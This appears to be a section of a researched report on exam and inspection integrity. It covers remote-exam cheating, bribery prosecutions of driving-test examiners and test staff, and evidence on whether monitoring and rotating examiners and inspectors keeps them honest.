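It is unclear how often deepfakes appear in exams. Entrust lists them among the threats that ETS faced and says its software can intercept them, but gives no case count or detection rate. Simpler methods may be more common. For example, the genuine candidate can sit in front of the camera while someone elsewhere controls the computer and answers the questions. The identity check then correctly confirms who the candidate is, so only securing the computer and the room can stop the cheating.

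### The return to test centres

Two large exam bodies decided that they could no longer secure most remote sittings. One was the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide, according to The Accountant, and introduced remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. It stopped selling most remote sittings of its on-demand exams on 4 November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams into centres from March 2026, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Students who had already bought a remote sitting could still use it until it expired.

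ACCA still offers remote exams in countries where it has no centre, and in all countries for one diploma in sustainability. If a student books in one country and sits the exam remotely in another, ACCA cancels the result. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, lists medical needs as a ground for a remote exam, but ACCA's own page lists only extra support inside its centres for students with a disability or illness.

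Kingsley Napley reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards, and that ACCA described the spread of AI tools as a "tipping point". This cheating goes beyond impersonation, since a candidate who passes the identity check can still get answers from a chatbot. The change affected a minority of students, as ACCA's Alan Hatfield told PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* that the vast majority already used centres.

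About 40 per cent of LSAT candidates took the test remotely until the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs it, required nearly everyone to come to a centre from the August 2026 test. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* reported that LSAC had announced the change in February, after a scandal the year before over cheating services in the remote test in mainland China. According to FindLaw, reports described services that used software to get round the security so that proxies could take the test, including in Canada and the United States.

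LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) gives two more reasons. Most candidates who can't finish because of technical or proctoring problems are testing remotely, and remote candidates also account for most score holds, in which LSAC delays a result for integrity reasons. If remote candidates are 40 per cent of the total and account for more than half of the holds, they are at least 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as candidates in a centre. But a hold is only a suspicion, and a camera watching one person for hours may pick up more odd behaviour than a proctor watching a room.

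LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* lists who may still apply to test at home:

- people whose disability arrangements require it
- US military personnel on active duty abroad, with their spouses and dependants
- candidates in the US, its territories and Canada who are more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with space
- candidates in the same places whose centre closes unexpectedly, if LSAC can't readily move them to another

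### What candidates lose

Remote exams save candidates a journey, and sometimes a hotel room and a day's pay. LSAC checked the addresses of candidates in its November 2025 test and found that 99.7 per cent of those in its domestic region lived within three hours of a centre and 93 per cent within one hour. About one in 15 therefore had a drive of one to three hours each way and didn't qualify for the distance exemption. Most candidates abroad don't qualify either, though centres there may be much further apart.

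Some disabled candidates are better off taking the exam at home. LSAC gives the example of a candidate who needs someone to read the questions aloud, which would disturb others in a shared room. Others may find it hard to travel to a test centre. A policy that offers support only at a centre can exclude these candidates, even when the centre is well equipped.

VICTVS's *ACCA and the End of Remote Exams* (2026) questions whether remote exams are as risky as people think. VICTVS sells exam services, so it has an interest in the answer, but centres do let impostors in, as the Long Island and Ibadan cases showed. FindLaw noted that LSAT centres may also need stronger identity checks. However, the impersonation website that Pierce examined advertised much higher prices for in-person exams than for online ones. If customers pay those prices, holding exams at a centre makes impersonation much more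 expensive but does not prevent it.

ETS has kept remote testing and added more checks. ETS and PSI, another exam company, use AI to help compare each candidate's face, voice and typing rhythm. Two people then review each warning without seeing each other's verdicts, and the companies act only when several signs agree, according to ETS (2026). ETS says the average time to detect an impersonator fell from 64 days to one, and the time from test to cancelled score fell from 109 days to about 18. These figures come from a press release about an award. They cover only the impostors ETS detected, so they don't show what share of impostors it catches.

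LSAC's policy seems the better compromise for a high-stakes exam whose candidates mostly live near a centre, because it makes the exam somewhat less convenient for most people but still lets those with the strongest reasons to stay at home take it there. Cheats will try to use these exceptions, so an exam body should apply its most demanding remote checks to them. An exam with candidates scattered across countries that have few centres might reasonably make the same choice as ETS.

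### Consent, deletion and people without papers

Biometric checks raise a privacy problem that passwords do not, because candidates can't change their faces after a leak. NIST requires organisations to get explicit and informed consent before collecting biometrics, and to publish how they use and protect the data and how long they keep it before deleting it. Pearson VUE says it encrypts palm templates in transit and stores them apart from a candidate's other information.

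Consent means less when the exam is the only way into a profession, because a nurse who refuses the scan may have to give up the job. NIST encourages organisations to offer more than one way to verify identity, and a centre could have trained staff compare faces by eye. The alternative has to be about as strict as the scan, because impostors will otherwise ask for it.

Deleting biometric records conflicts with the search for repeat sitters, because a one-to-many search can only match records that still exist. A professional sitter has more reason than anyone to ask for his records to be deleted. NIST recommends that organisations delete biometrics on request but lets them refuse if they publish a justification. It also requires a privacy assessment before any one-to-many search. An exam body could keep the records for as long as a false certificate would do harm, but for a professional licence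 that might mean holding the faces of people who did nothing wrong for a whole career.

Some honest people cannot pass the ordinary check, for example because they recently changed their name, lost their papers in a flood or have no fixed address. NIST provides for trusted referees, specially trained staff who can accept other evidence and must record their reasons. Someone who knows the applicant can also vouch for them, after passing an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's. NIST also requires a way for people to complain and have mistakes corrected, which is important when most flags are false.

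### When the proctor is part of the fraud

A bribed proctor can admit an impostor however accurate the scanner is. He can ignore the warning on the screen, enter the result by hand, or let the real candidate scan her palm and then give her seat to the impostor.

False alarms make a corrupt proctor harder to detect. In the example with 100,000 candidates, honest staff correctly overrule the software about 500 times, and a corrupt decision to overrule it looks the same. To detect it, the exam body would have to keep the photograph behind every overruled flag and have someone at another site, who doesn't know the proctor, check it again. Even that fails if the proctor takes the photograph before the swap.

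NIST warns that collusion is possible whenever staff take part directly in identity checks. It requires controls to detect and prevent collusion, but lets each organisation choose the controls.

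## How are examiners and test staff bribed, and what catches them?

Much of what is known about bribed examiners in the United States comes from prosecutions over commercial driver's licences, which people need to drive heavy lorries, tankers and school buses. The briber may be the applicant, a driving school or an employer who wants drivers on the road.

### Bottled water and a new driveway

In Massachusetts, a unit of the State Police runs the practical test, which consists of a vehicle inspection, basic manoeuvres and a drive on the road. The unit reports the scores to the Registry of Motor Vehicles, which issues the licences. The pass rate fell from 48 per cent in 2019 to 41 per cent in 2022, according to *Former Massachusetts State Police Sergeant Convicted of Bribery and Extortion Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025).

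Sergeant Gary Cederquist ran the unit. Between about February 2019 and January 2023, he and his co-conspirators agreed to pass certain applicants, whom they called "golden", however they performed. There were 40 of these applicants, according to the prosecutors' announcement of the verdict. Cederquist texted a friend that one of them "should have failed about 10 times already". Trooper Calvin Butner passed three applicants who had failed and five who had taken no test, according to the prosecutors' *Former Massachusetts State Trooper Sentenced to Prison for Conspiracy* (2025). Another trooper, Perry Mendes, admitted cutting tests short and putting false information on score sheets, according to their *Former State Trooper Sentenced to Prison for Conspiracy* (2025).

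The bribes were mostly goods. A friend of Cederquist's who worked for a water company delivered cases of bottled water, iced tea, coffee and sweets to the office trailer at the test site. The indictment alleged that Butner gave this friend a key to the yard so he could deliver when the site was closed, according to The Trucker's *4 Massachusetts state troopers arrested in CDL bribery scheme* (2024). Prosecutors also said the co-owner of an asphalt company had supplied a new driveway, and that his son got a licence without taking the test.

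Prosecutors valued the water company's goods at $8,300 and the driveway at more than $10,000. They also accused Cederquist of taking a snowblower worth nearly $2,000 and a $750 granite post and mailbox, but the jury acquitted him of extorting those (Murphy, 2025, *Retired Massachusetts State Police sergeant guilty of extortion, rigging license tests*). The judge later ordered him to forfeit $18,300, which matches the combined value of the water company's goods and the driveway.

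The $18,300 spread over 40 applicants is less than $460 each, and many of them may have paid nothing. Six were state troopers whom Cederquist recorded as passing the test for articulated lorries, although none had taken a real test. Murphy reported that the indictment also listed relatives of police officers and a local firefighter among the favoured applicants. Loyalty to colleagues seems to have led to many of the false passes, which a search for suspicious payments would have missed.

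On 2 May 2025, the jury convicted Cederquist on 48 counts, including extortion and falsifying records, and acquitted him on nine. On 14 October, a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and fined him $30,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Former Massachusetts State Police Sergeant Sentenced to Six Years in Prison*, 2025). The other defendants received much lighter sentences.

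| Defendant | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Cederquist | Sergeant in charge of the unit | Six years in prison |
| Eric Mathison | Water company employee | A year and a day in prison |
| Calvin Butner | Trooper and examiner | Three months in prison; prosecutors had asked for 15 |
| Perry Mendes | Trooper and examiner | One month in prison; prosecutors had asked for a year |
| Scott Camara | Truck-driving school employee | One month in prison |
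| Joel Rogers | Trooper and examiner | Deferred prosecution, with the charges dropped if he meets certain conditions |

The scheme had been running for nearly four years when the State Police learned, at the end of 2022, that federal agents were investigating the unit. The force began its own inquiry and transferred Cederquist in February 2023, according to Massachusetts State Police's *Statement of Colonel Mawn and Background Regarding Investigation into Commercial Driver Licensing* (2024). Neither the force's statement nor the prosecutors' announcements explain what prompted the federal investigation. Text messages were important evidence at trial because in them the examiners described how badly golden applicants had driven, while the official score sheets showed passes.

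### A $500 offer in Idaho

Idaho contracts with third-party examiners to run its commercial driving tests. On 2 July 2025, Ryan Basnaw offered one of them $500 in cash to give him a passing score without a test, so that he could have three restrictions removed from his licence. He pleaded guilty to bribery, which carried a maximum of ten years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Idaho, *Meridian Man Pleads Guilty to Bribing Commercial Driver's License Skills Tester*, 2026). In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to time served and a $2,000 fine (Guthrie, *Idaho man sentenced after pleading guilty in CDL fraud case*, 2026).

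The examiner may have reported the offer, since prosecutors mentioned no charge against anyone but Basnaw in their announcement. A third-party tester in Utah probably reported an applicant's $1,000 offer in 2015, since the state's licensing division alerted investigators that same month, according to DOT-OIG's *Utah Man Convicted and Sentenced for Bribery Related to CDL Fraud* (2016), a notice from the US transport department's inspector general.

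Kelly Goodman, who had been an Idaho examiner since the 1990s, took at least $38,000 in bribes between December 2017 and May 2020 and was sentenced to two years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Idaho's *Former Idaho Commercial Driver's License Skills Tester Sentenced to 2 Years* (2023). At $500 each, that would be 76 false passes, though the announcement doesn't give his price. Goodman's sentence may have made other examiners more careful, but it didn't stop Basnaw from making his offer two years later.

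An applicant takes a large risk by offering money to a stranger, but a driving-school owner who sees the same examiner every week can first find out whether the examiner is willing. In Brockton, Massachusetts, one school's owner paid a road-test examiner more than $20,000 to pass learners, including some who never turned up. The owner was sentenced to one day in prison, already served, followed by supervised release and a $5,500 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Former Driving School Owner Sentenced for RMV Bribery Conspiracy* (2026).

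Bribery can also involve the office that is supposed to check the examiner's work. In September 2026 a former employee of Louisiana's licensing office and a former third-party tester pleaded guilty to bribery. Between 2020 and 2024, more than 100 people obtained commercial driving licences without meeting the requirements, according to *2 plead guilty in Louisiana in CDL fraud scheme* (Guthrie, 2026).

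### How to buy an exam room

William Singer, a Californian admissions consultant, bribed university sports coaches to get his clients' children into selective universities. He also sold false SAT and ACT scores. Parents paid between $15,000 and $75,000 per test, often as a sham donation to his charity, according to the US Justice Department, which announced the first charges in March 2019.

To get the student a private room, Singer first told parents to have their child assessed for a learning disability and apply for extra time, which could also spread the exam over two days. The parents then asked to move the exam to a school in Houston or another in West Hollywood, giving an excuse such as a family wedding. Singer had bribed the test administrators at both schools, paying as much as $10,000 per test.

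Mark Riddell, who coached students for entrance exams at a Florida sports academy, usually received $10,000 for each test. Sometimes he took the exam in the student's name. At other times he gave the student the answers during the exam or corrected the answer sheet afterward. In those cases, the right student had shown genuine identification and sat through the exam, so even a perfect face scan would not have detected the cheating.

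The photographs that both testing companies had required since 2012 didn't help either, because staff at the test centre were responsible for comparing them with the candidates. Many disabled students need extra time and a quiet room, so abolishing these arrangements would harm those who need them. It would be better for the testing company to choose the centre, or send its own proctor, whenever a candidate takes the test alone.

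Prosecutors discovered the scheme by accident. A financier under investigation for securities fraud told them that Yale's head women's soccer coach had asked him for a bribe, and the coach led them to Singer. A judge sentenced Singer to three and a half years in prison in January 2023. Riddell got four months, and the actress Felicity Huffman, who had paid $15,000 to have her daughter's answers corrected, got 14 days.

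### A job offer instead of cash

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of American audit firms. It picks a sample of each firm's audits and keeps the selection confidential until shortly before the inspection, so that the firm can't tidy up the files. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had done poorly in these inspections and was eager to improve.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. He brought confidential documents and soon told his new colleagues which of their audits the regulator planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, still at the PCAOB, passed him more information while seeking a job at KPMG, which then hired her too. According to prosecutors, another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, leaked later inspection plans and asked for help getting a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the leaked plans to recheck those audits before the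 inspectors arrived.

These employees wanted a career, and audit firms can legally hire former inspectors. A ban on gifts doesn't cover a salary, and a search for unexplained payments won't find one. A cooling-off period, a minimum time before inspectors may join a firm they have inspected, would have kept Sweet out of KPMG in 2015. But an inspector could still leak in the hope of a later job, so inspectors also need to declare job talks as soon as the talks begin and lose access to files about that firm.

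The leak came to light in February 2017, after a KPMG partner who had received advance notice of an inspection reported it within the firm. KPMG later fired several of the people involved. In 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner. The judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison and Middendorf to a year and a day. In 2022 an appeals court held in another case that a government agency's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws, which made the legal basis for these convictions doubtful.

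KPMG itself paid $50 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The settlement also covered KPMG auditors who had shared answers to the firm's internal training exams. Some had altered the exam software to lower the pass mark.

### Working alone with nobody to contradict the result

In Massachusetts, one examiner could record a pass by filling in a score sheet, and the Registry had no other record of the drive. The administrators Singer bribed controlled a room with only one candidate in it. If an examiner in a busy hall helped a candidate, other candidates and proctors might notice.

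Driving examiners also have discretion, so a colleague reading the score sheet can't tell leniency from bribery. A multiple-choice paper allows less discretion, so someone who cheats has to change the answers, as Riddell did, and the altered paper may survive as evidence.

Bribers and examiners came to trust each other through repeated contact. Mathison and Cederquist were friends, and Sweet had worked with Holder and Wada. Rotating examiners can interrupt these relationships, but it would not have been enough in Massachusetts, where the sergeant in charge and three of his examiners were all in the scheme.

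### What US federal rules require

Federal law sets minimum safeguards that states must apply to commercial driving tests. The main rules are in three sections of the Code of Federal Regulations: 383.75 on third-party testing (FindLaw, 2025), 384.228 on training and background checks (eCFR, *Minimum Standards for Substantial Compliance by States*, 2026), and 384.229 on monitoring (reproduced in part by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, 2024). The eCFR is a continuously updated online version of the Code.

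| Safeguard | State examiners | Third-party examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Formal training before certification | Required | Required |
| Criminal background check | Required | Required |
| Covert and open monitoring of tests, at least every two years | Required | Required |
| A database of each examiner's pass and fail rates | Required | Required |
| A covert applicant, joint scoring or retests of a sample, at least every two years | Not in these sections | Required |
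| Unannounced inspection of records, at least every two years | Not in these sections | Required |
| Test schedule sent to the state two business days ahead | Not in these sections | Required |
| Bond to pay for retests after a fraud | Not in these sections | Required, except for government bodies |

To meet the fifth requirement, the state can send an employee to take the test posing as an ordinary applicant, have an employee score a test alongside the examiner, or retest some of the drivers the examiner has tested. Joint scoring is the weakest against bribery, because a corrupt examiner will follow the rules while a state employee is watching, but it can reveal an examiner who habitually scores too generously.

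Inspectors must compare licence holders' recorded results with the score sheets in the third-party tester's files. They can also use the test schedule to arrive unannounced when a test should be taking place and check that it is. Third-party testers must use approved routes and keep score sheets for the current year and the previous two. An examiner who also works as an instructor may not test their own students.

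An examiner who tests fewer than ten applicants in a year loses certification unless they take refresher training or a state examiner observes a test. This rule is mainly about competence, but it also makes pass rates slightly more useful, because a pass rate based on only a few tests isn't very informative.

Background checks keep out applicants with a known criminal history. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already treated any fraud conviction as grounds for barring an examiner. The Idaho Transportation Department's *Skills Test Examiner Application 2025* (2026) requires applicants to agree to fingerprinting for a criminal check and to sign an agreement with the state. But a check at the start of a career is weak evidence of what an examiner might do twenty years later, and Goodman had been an examiner since the 1990s.

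### Why the rules did not stop the schemes

The federal rules on covert monitoring and background checks date from 2011, eight years before the Massachusetts scheme began. The State Police examiners appear to count as state examiners, so covert monitoring applied to them but the stricter rules for third parties did not. It is unclear how often Massachusetts monitored them or whether the monitoring covered any golden tests. The rules for third-party examiners were also in force when Goodman took bribes in Idaho and during the Louisiana scheme.

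Undercover applicants are good at catching an examiner who sells passes to anyone. In Massachusetts, though, one with no connection to the troopers would probably have been given an honest test. Detecting the favouritism would have required posing as a trooper's cousin or a new driver for the water company. An undercover applicant can also hint at a bribe, but the agency must be careful not to pressure an honest examiner into a crime.

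Comparing pass rates would probably have missed the scheme too. Forty applicants in four years is about ten a year, shared among several examiners. Suppose one examiner tests 500 people a year and would honestly pass 41 per cent, or 205. Ten false passes would raise that to 215, or 43 per cent, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. The database is much better at detecting an examiner who passes nearly everyone.

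Retesting a random sample of applicants would have found a golden applicant only by luck, unless the sample was large. Retests could do better if the state picked applicants who had a personal or business link to the examiner, or whose tests finished unusually quickly.

After 2022 the Massachusetts State Police required body cameras for every commercial driving test, moved its records to an electronic system and increased unannounced visits by supervisors. The cameras most directly provide the missing second record, because a reviewer can see whether the test took place and whether the lorry was the right class. However, the reviewer needs to come from outside the unit. Cederquist was himself the supervisor, so extra supervisor visits would have achieved little under him.

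### Splitting the job between people who don't know each other

Massachusetts formally separated the duties of testing applicants, which the police did, and issuing licences, which the Registry did. But the Registry relied on the score the police reported. The second office needs its own evidence, such as the video or the vehicle's location record, to detect a false result from the first.

A two-person rule requires two people to be present for the same step or to approve it. If 5 per cent of examiners were corrupt and an agency paired them at random, about one pair in 400 would consist of two corrupt examiners. This assumes that corruption is spread at random. The chance is far higher in a small unit whose boss recruits colleagues into the scheme, so the second person should come from another office and report to another manager. Two examiners cost more than one, so the rule is easier to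 justify for a candidate alone in a room than for every lorry test.

Gift bans apply before either side has named a price. A bribery prosecution usually has to link the gift to an official act, and the Massachusetts jury did not convict on the charges over the snowblower and the mailbox. An employer with a strict gift ban only has to show that the examiner accepted something. Massachusetts law already barred public employees from taking gifts worth $50 or more because of their position, yet crates of water kept arriving at a government test site. A ban also needs someone to enforce it and a way for colleagues to report the gifts they see.

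Protected reporting gives staff a confidential way to raise a concern and penalizes anyone who retaliates. Reports should go outside the chain of command, because an honest trooper in Cederquist's unit who followed the usual route would have reported the bribery to Cederquist. Examiners also need an easy way to report offers they have refused, since the same applicant may try to bribe another examiner the next day.

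A whistleblower's report ended the KPMG leak. Tips also exposed 43 per cent of the workplace frauds in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey, *Occupational Fraud 2024*, more than three times the share of the next most common method. The survey covers only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many a hotline misses. It does suggest that a body with good cameras but no hotline lacks the more effective way to detect fraud.

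### Do these controls deter bribery?

The federal rules have been in force for years. The prosecutions show that the rules didn't stop everyone, but not how many examiners turned down a bribe because they feared an undercover applicant. The Massachusetts State Police says its reforms have significantly improved accountability but offers no figures. In February 2026 the US transport department announced plans to evaluate the commercial licence examination process, according to Land Line's *Idaho man busted for CDL bribe* (2026).

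An experiment on road building provides better evidence. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia and told a random selection of villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken counted the gap between the official accounts and that estimate as missing spending. The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

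The audits in Indonesia were certain and the villagers knew about them in advance, whereas a driving examiner may face one covert check in two years. The experiment therefore supports frequent checks that staff expect, without knowing which test will be checked. Olken also found that officials in the audited villages gave more of the paid work to their relatives. As stealing money became riskier, some of the corruption shifted to these family favours, which are harder for an auditor to prove. A licensing agency that looks only for cash bribes could see a similar shift, with more examiners passing their friends without payment.

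## Does rotating examiners keep them honest?

Courts don't enforce bribes, so a candidate has no legal remedy if an examiner takes her money and fails her anyway, and an examiner has none if a driving school promises to pay later and never does. Both sides need another reason to keep their word. Usually it is that they expect to deal with each other again, which rotation makes less likely.

### Why a bribe depends on the next one

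Suppose a driving school regularly pays the same examiner for false passes, and each future meeting is worth 100 to her. Money later is worth less to her than money now, partly because the arrangement might end first, so she multiplies the value by 0.9 for each meeting she has to wait. Economists call this number the discount factor. The next meeting is worth 90 today, the one after it 81, and the whole endless series adds up to 900:

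100 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 900

She could instead keep today's bribe and grade honestly. Suppose this would gain her 200, because she would avoid the work and risk of faking a score sheet. The school would then stop paying her, and she would lose 900. She therefore delivers the false pass, and the school can pay her with some confidence that she will.

Suppose instead that the agency draws the examiner for each test at random from a pool of ten. The school then has a one-in-ten chance of getting the same examiner each time, so her future dealings with it are worth only 90. She now does better by keeping the bribe and grading honestly than by keeping her side of the bargain. The school can work this out too, so it has little reason to offer a bribe. The bargain fails even though the examiner is no more honest than before and no more likely to be caught.

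With these figures, the bargain breaks down when the chance of meeting again falls below 200 ÷ 900, or about 22 per cent, which would take a pool of at least five examiners. At a small centre where two examiners take turns, future dealings are still worth 450, so the bargain would easily clear the 200 needed to sustain it.

A broker can undo the effect of a large pool of examiners. If he buys passes for ten schools of the same size, he will meet each examiner as often as one school did before rotation, and his future business will again be worth 900 to her. The argument also applies only to bribes that depend on repeat business, and an applicant who offers a stranger $500, as one did in Idaho, may never need another pass.

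### Strangers and partners in the laboratory

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in posts exposed to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea with an experiment at the University of Bonn. In each session, nine people played firms and nine played public officials for 30 rounds, with real money at stake.

In each round a firm could offer an official a bribe of between one and nine talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm two talers. The official could refuse the bribe or accept it and receive three times the amount. If she accepted, both players faced a 0.3 per cent chance of being disqualified and losing everything they had earned in the game. A pair that exchanged bribes in all 30 rounds would have had about a 9 per cent chance of disqualification.

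The official then made either an honest or a corrupt decision. The honest one paid the firm and the official 36 talers each. The corrupt one paid 56 to the firm and 30 to the official, and cost each of the other 16 participants three talers. The official already had the bribe, so returning the favour cost her six talers. She had a financial reason to do it only if it would bring her more bribes later.

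Abbink matched firms and officials at random in every round and compared them with fixed pairs from an earlier experiment.

| | Fixed pairs | Random partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| How much more firms offered after a corrupt decision than after an honest one | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |

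Average offers fell by 44 per cent and corrupt decisions by two-thirds. Officials with changing partners refused bribes about as often as those in fixed pairs, but were less likely to return the favour after receiving an offer. This is what the repeated-dealing argument predicts. However, officials still made corrupt decisions in one round in seven, which shows that some people return a favour even when they cannot know whether they will meet the same firm again.

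The players were mostly students, who earned an average of about 18 euros each, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. Unlike real bribers, they could not talk to each other, recognise a partner or warn others about an official who kept the money. The experiment also left out the cost of training people for new posts. It is good evidence that rotation weakens this kind of bargain, but a licensing agency shouldn't expect bribery to fall by two-thirds. Abbink's 2004 journal article, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, reached the same general conclusion.

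Later experiments mostly had similar results. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when their partners changed. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered a bribe, but officials accepted fewer bribes. Abbink, by contrast, had found that rotation made offers smaller but did not clearly change how often officials refused them. The commitment may explain the difference, because a firm risks less by bribing a stranger who is bound to return the favour.

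### A new partner in the same audit firm

The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, limits the lead partner on a listed company's audit to five years in a row, but the partner's firm can keep the client indefinitely. EU Regulation 537/2014 also requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years. Member states may allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit.

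In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied the American rule using data from the audit regulator, the PCAOB. Their sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner improved them. After a compulsory change, audit hours rose and fees fell, so the audit firms seem to have absorbed the cost of learning about the client.

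These results give little support to the five-year limit. But because American law makes partners leave a client after five years, the study can't show whether audits would get worse if they stayed longer.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang found in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* that audits in China were better in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner. They measured quality using records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors ask for before a company publishes its accounts. Rotation may act as a check on departing partners, who know that a successor will soon see their work, and the successor may notice things that the old partner had stopped questioning.

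The results may differ for several reasons. The PCAOB already inspected American audits, so a successor's review may have added less there than in China. Gipper and colleagues also found that American firms used "shadowing" to prepare for a new lead partner, which preserves knowledge of the client but makes the newcomer's view less fresh.

The successor may also be reluctant to expose a colleague's mistakes. CUHK Business School, in Hong Kong, says close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China are a reason to question whether compulsory rotation works. Changing the whole firm, as the EU requires, makes these ties less likely, but it also loses far more knowledge of the client, and the new firm still wants to keep the client that pays it.

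### When the same inspector comes back

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to factories that make medical devices. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah examined whether the results of these visits predicted later product recalls. They studied 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years, according to a notice from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017).

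Inspection results predicted recalls well when the investigator was new to the plant, but became unreliable when the same investigator kept returning. The risk of a recall was 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third. Siemsen suggested that the plant's managers may relax their standards once they know the investigator.

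The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits, so the 57 per cent figure is much less certain than the 21 per cent figure. The FDA may also have tended to send investigators back to troubled plants, which would make recalls more common after repeat visits even if familiarity did no harm. The researchers found the higher risk regardless of the inspection's outcome, which partly answers this objection, but a plant can have problems that the investigator suspects but does not record.

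The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent, for an extra $800,000 in travel, which is only $8,000 for each recall prevented. A rough calculation gives a smaller benefit, about 8 per cent of recalls, if every visit carries equal weight and the risk stays 57 per cent higher from the third visit onwards. The researchers' estimate could still be right if the plants with the most repeat visits also had the most recalls. Even at 8 per cent, the cost would be only about $20,000 for each recall prevented.

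Restaurant inspectors in Florida also seem to become less thorough when they return to the same restaurant. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. After adjusting for differences in how strict inspectors are, they concluded that inspectors probably pay more attention on a first visit.

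A change of inspector appears to make more difference than a change of audit partner in the United States. This may be because an FDA investigator or restaurant inspector can be new to almost everyone on the site, while a new audit partner takes over from a colleague and often inherits the same staff and files.

None of the field studies measured bribery, so their results are better evidence on capture and inattention. Abbink explained that field evidence on bribery is hard to get because corruption is hidden and because governments usually introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are already being more careful. A fall in bribery after a reform might therefore have little to do with the rotation.

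### Living beside the reactor

Rotation is harder when examiners work inside the organisation they examine, as embedded evaluators now do at AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced this problem since 1978, when it began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Resident inspectors can watch daily work and respond quickly to incidents, but they also see the same managers every day. By 1980 Congress was worried that this contact would make inspectors lose their objectivity.

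The NRC has several times changed its limit on how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant. The entries up to 1998 come from *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's top staff official.

| Year | Limit at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Keeping inspectors objective |
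| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Loss of experienced inspectors through forced moves |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at the plant |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | Saving on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty in filling posts |

The 1984 change followed criticism from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office pointed out that an inspector typically needed one to two years to learn a plant. An inspector who needs two years is fully proficient for only a third of a three-year tour, compared with 60 per cent of a five-year tour and 80 per cent of a ten-year one.

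Moves are also expensive for inspectors and their families. In 1983 the NRC estimated that an inspector lost about $7,700 on average by relocating. In the late 1990s the agency planned to suspend the five-year rule for two years, which it expected to save $1.75 million. By 2013, the agency's inspection manual gave seven years as the standard maximum (NRC, 2013).

The commissioners approved the ten-year limit in September 2025, according to their secretary's memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) explains that resident inspectors live in the communities around their plants, so having to move every seven years makes the posts hard to fill. In June 2026, the NRC extended the limit to resident inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities, according to *Change Notice 26-028* (NRC, 2026).

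The NRC also tries to keep residents objective in other ways. Its current manual chapter, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, requires each resident to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers should watch their inspectors at work at least once a year, where practicable, and must record their objectivity in annual reviews. A week elsewhere is much cheaper than a house move and lets an inspector see how another plant handles the same problems. But the inspector keeps the same relationships at the home plant, and a manager on a short visit may not notice that an inspector has gradually become more lenient.

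The agency's 2025 rating for giving residents this wider experience was red, the worst grade, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). Aird, a branch chief at the NRC, blamed the government shutdown late that year and expected the rating to recover in 2026. Seven resident offices were less than 90 per cent staffed during the year, though staffing had improved.

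The NRC also announced in 2026 that it would reduce the size and frequency of its broader regional inspections, while keeping at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Regional inspectors give a second opinion on a plant that the residents may have become too familiar with, so longer tours for residents are riskier when fewer outsiders visit.

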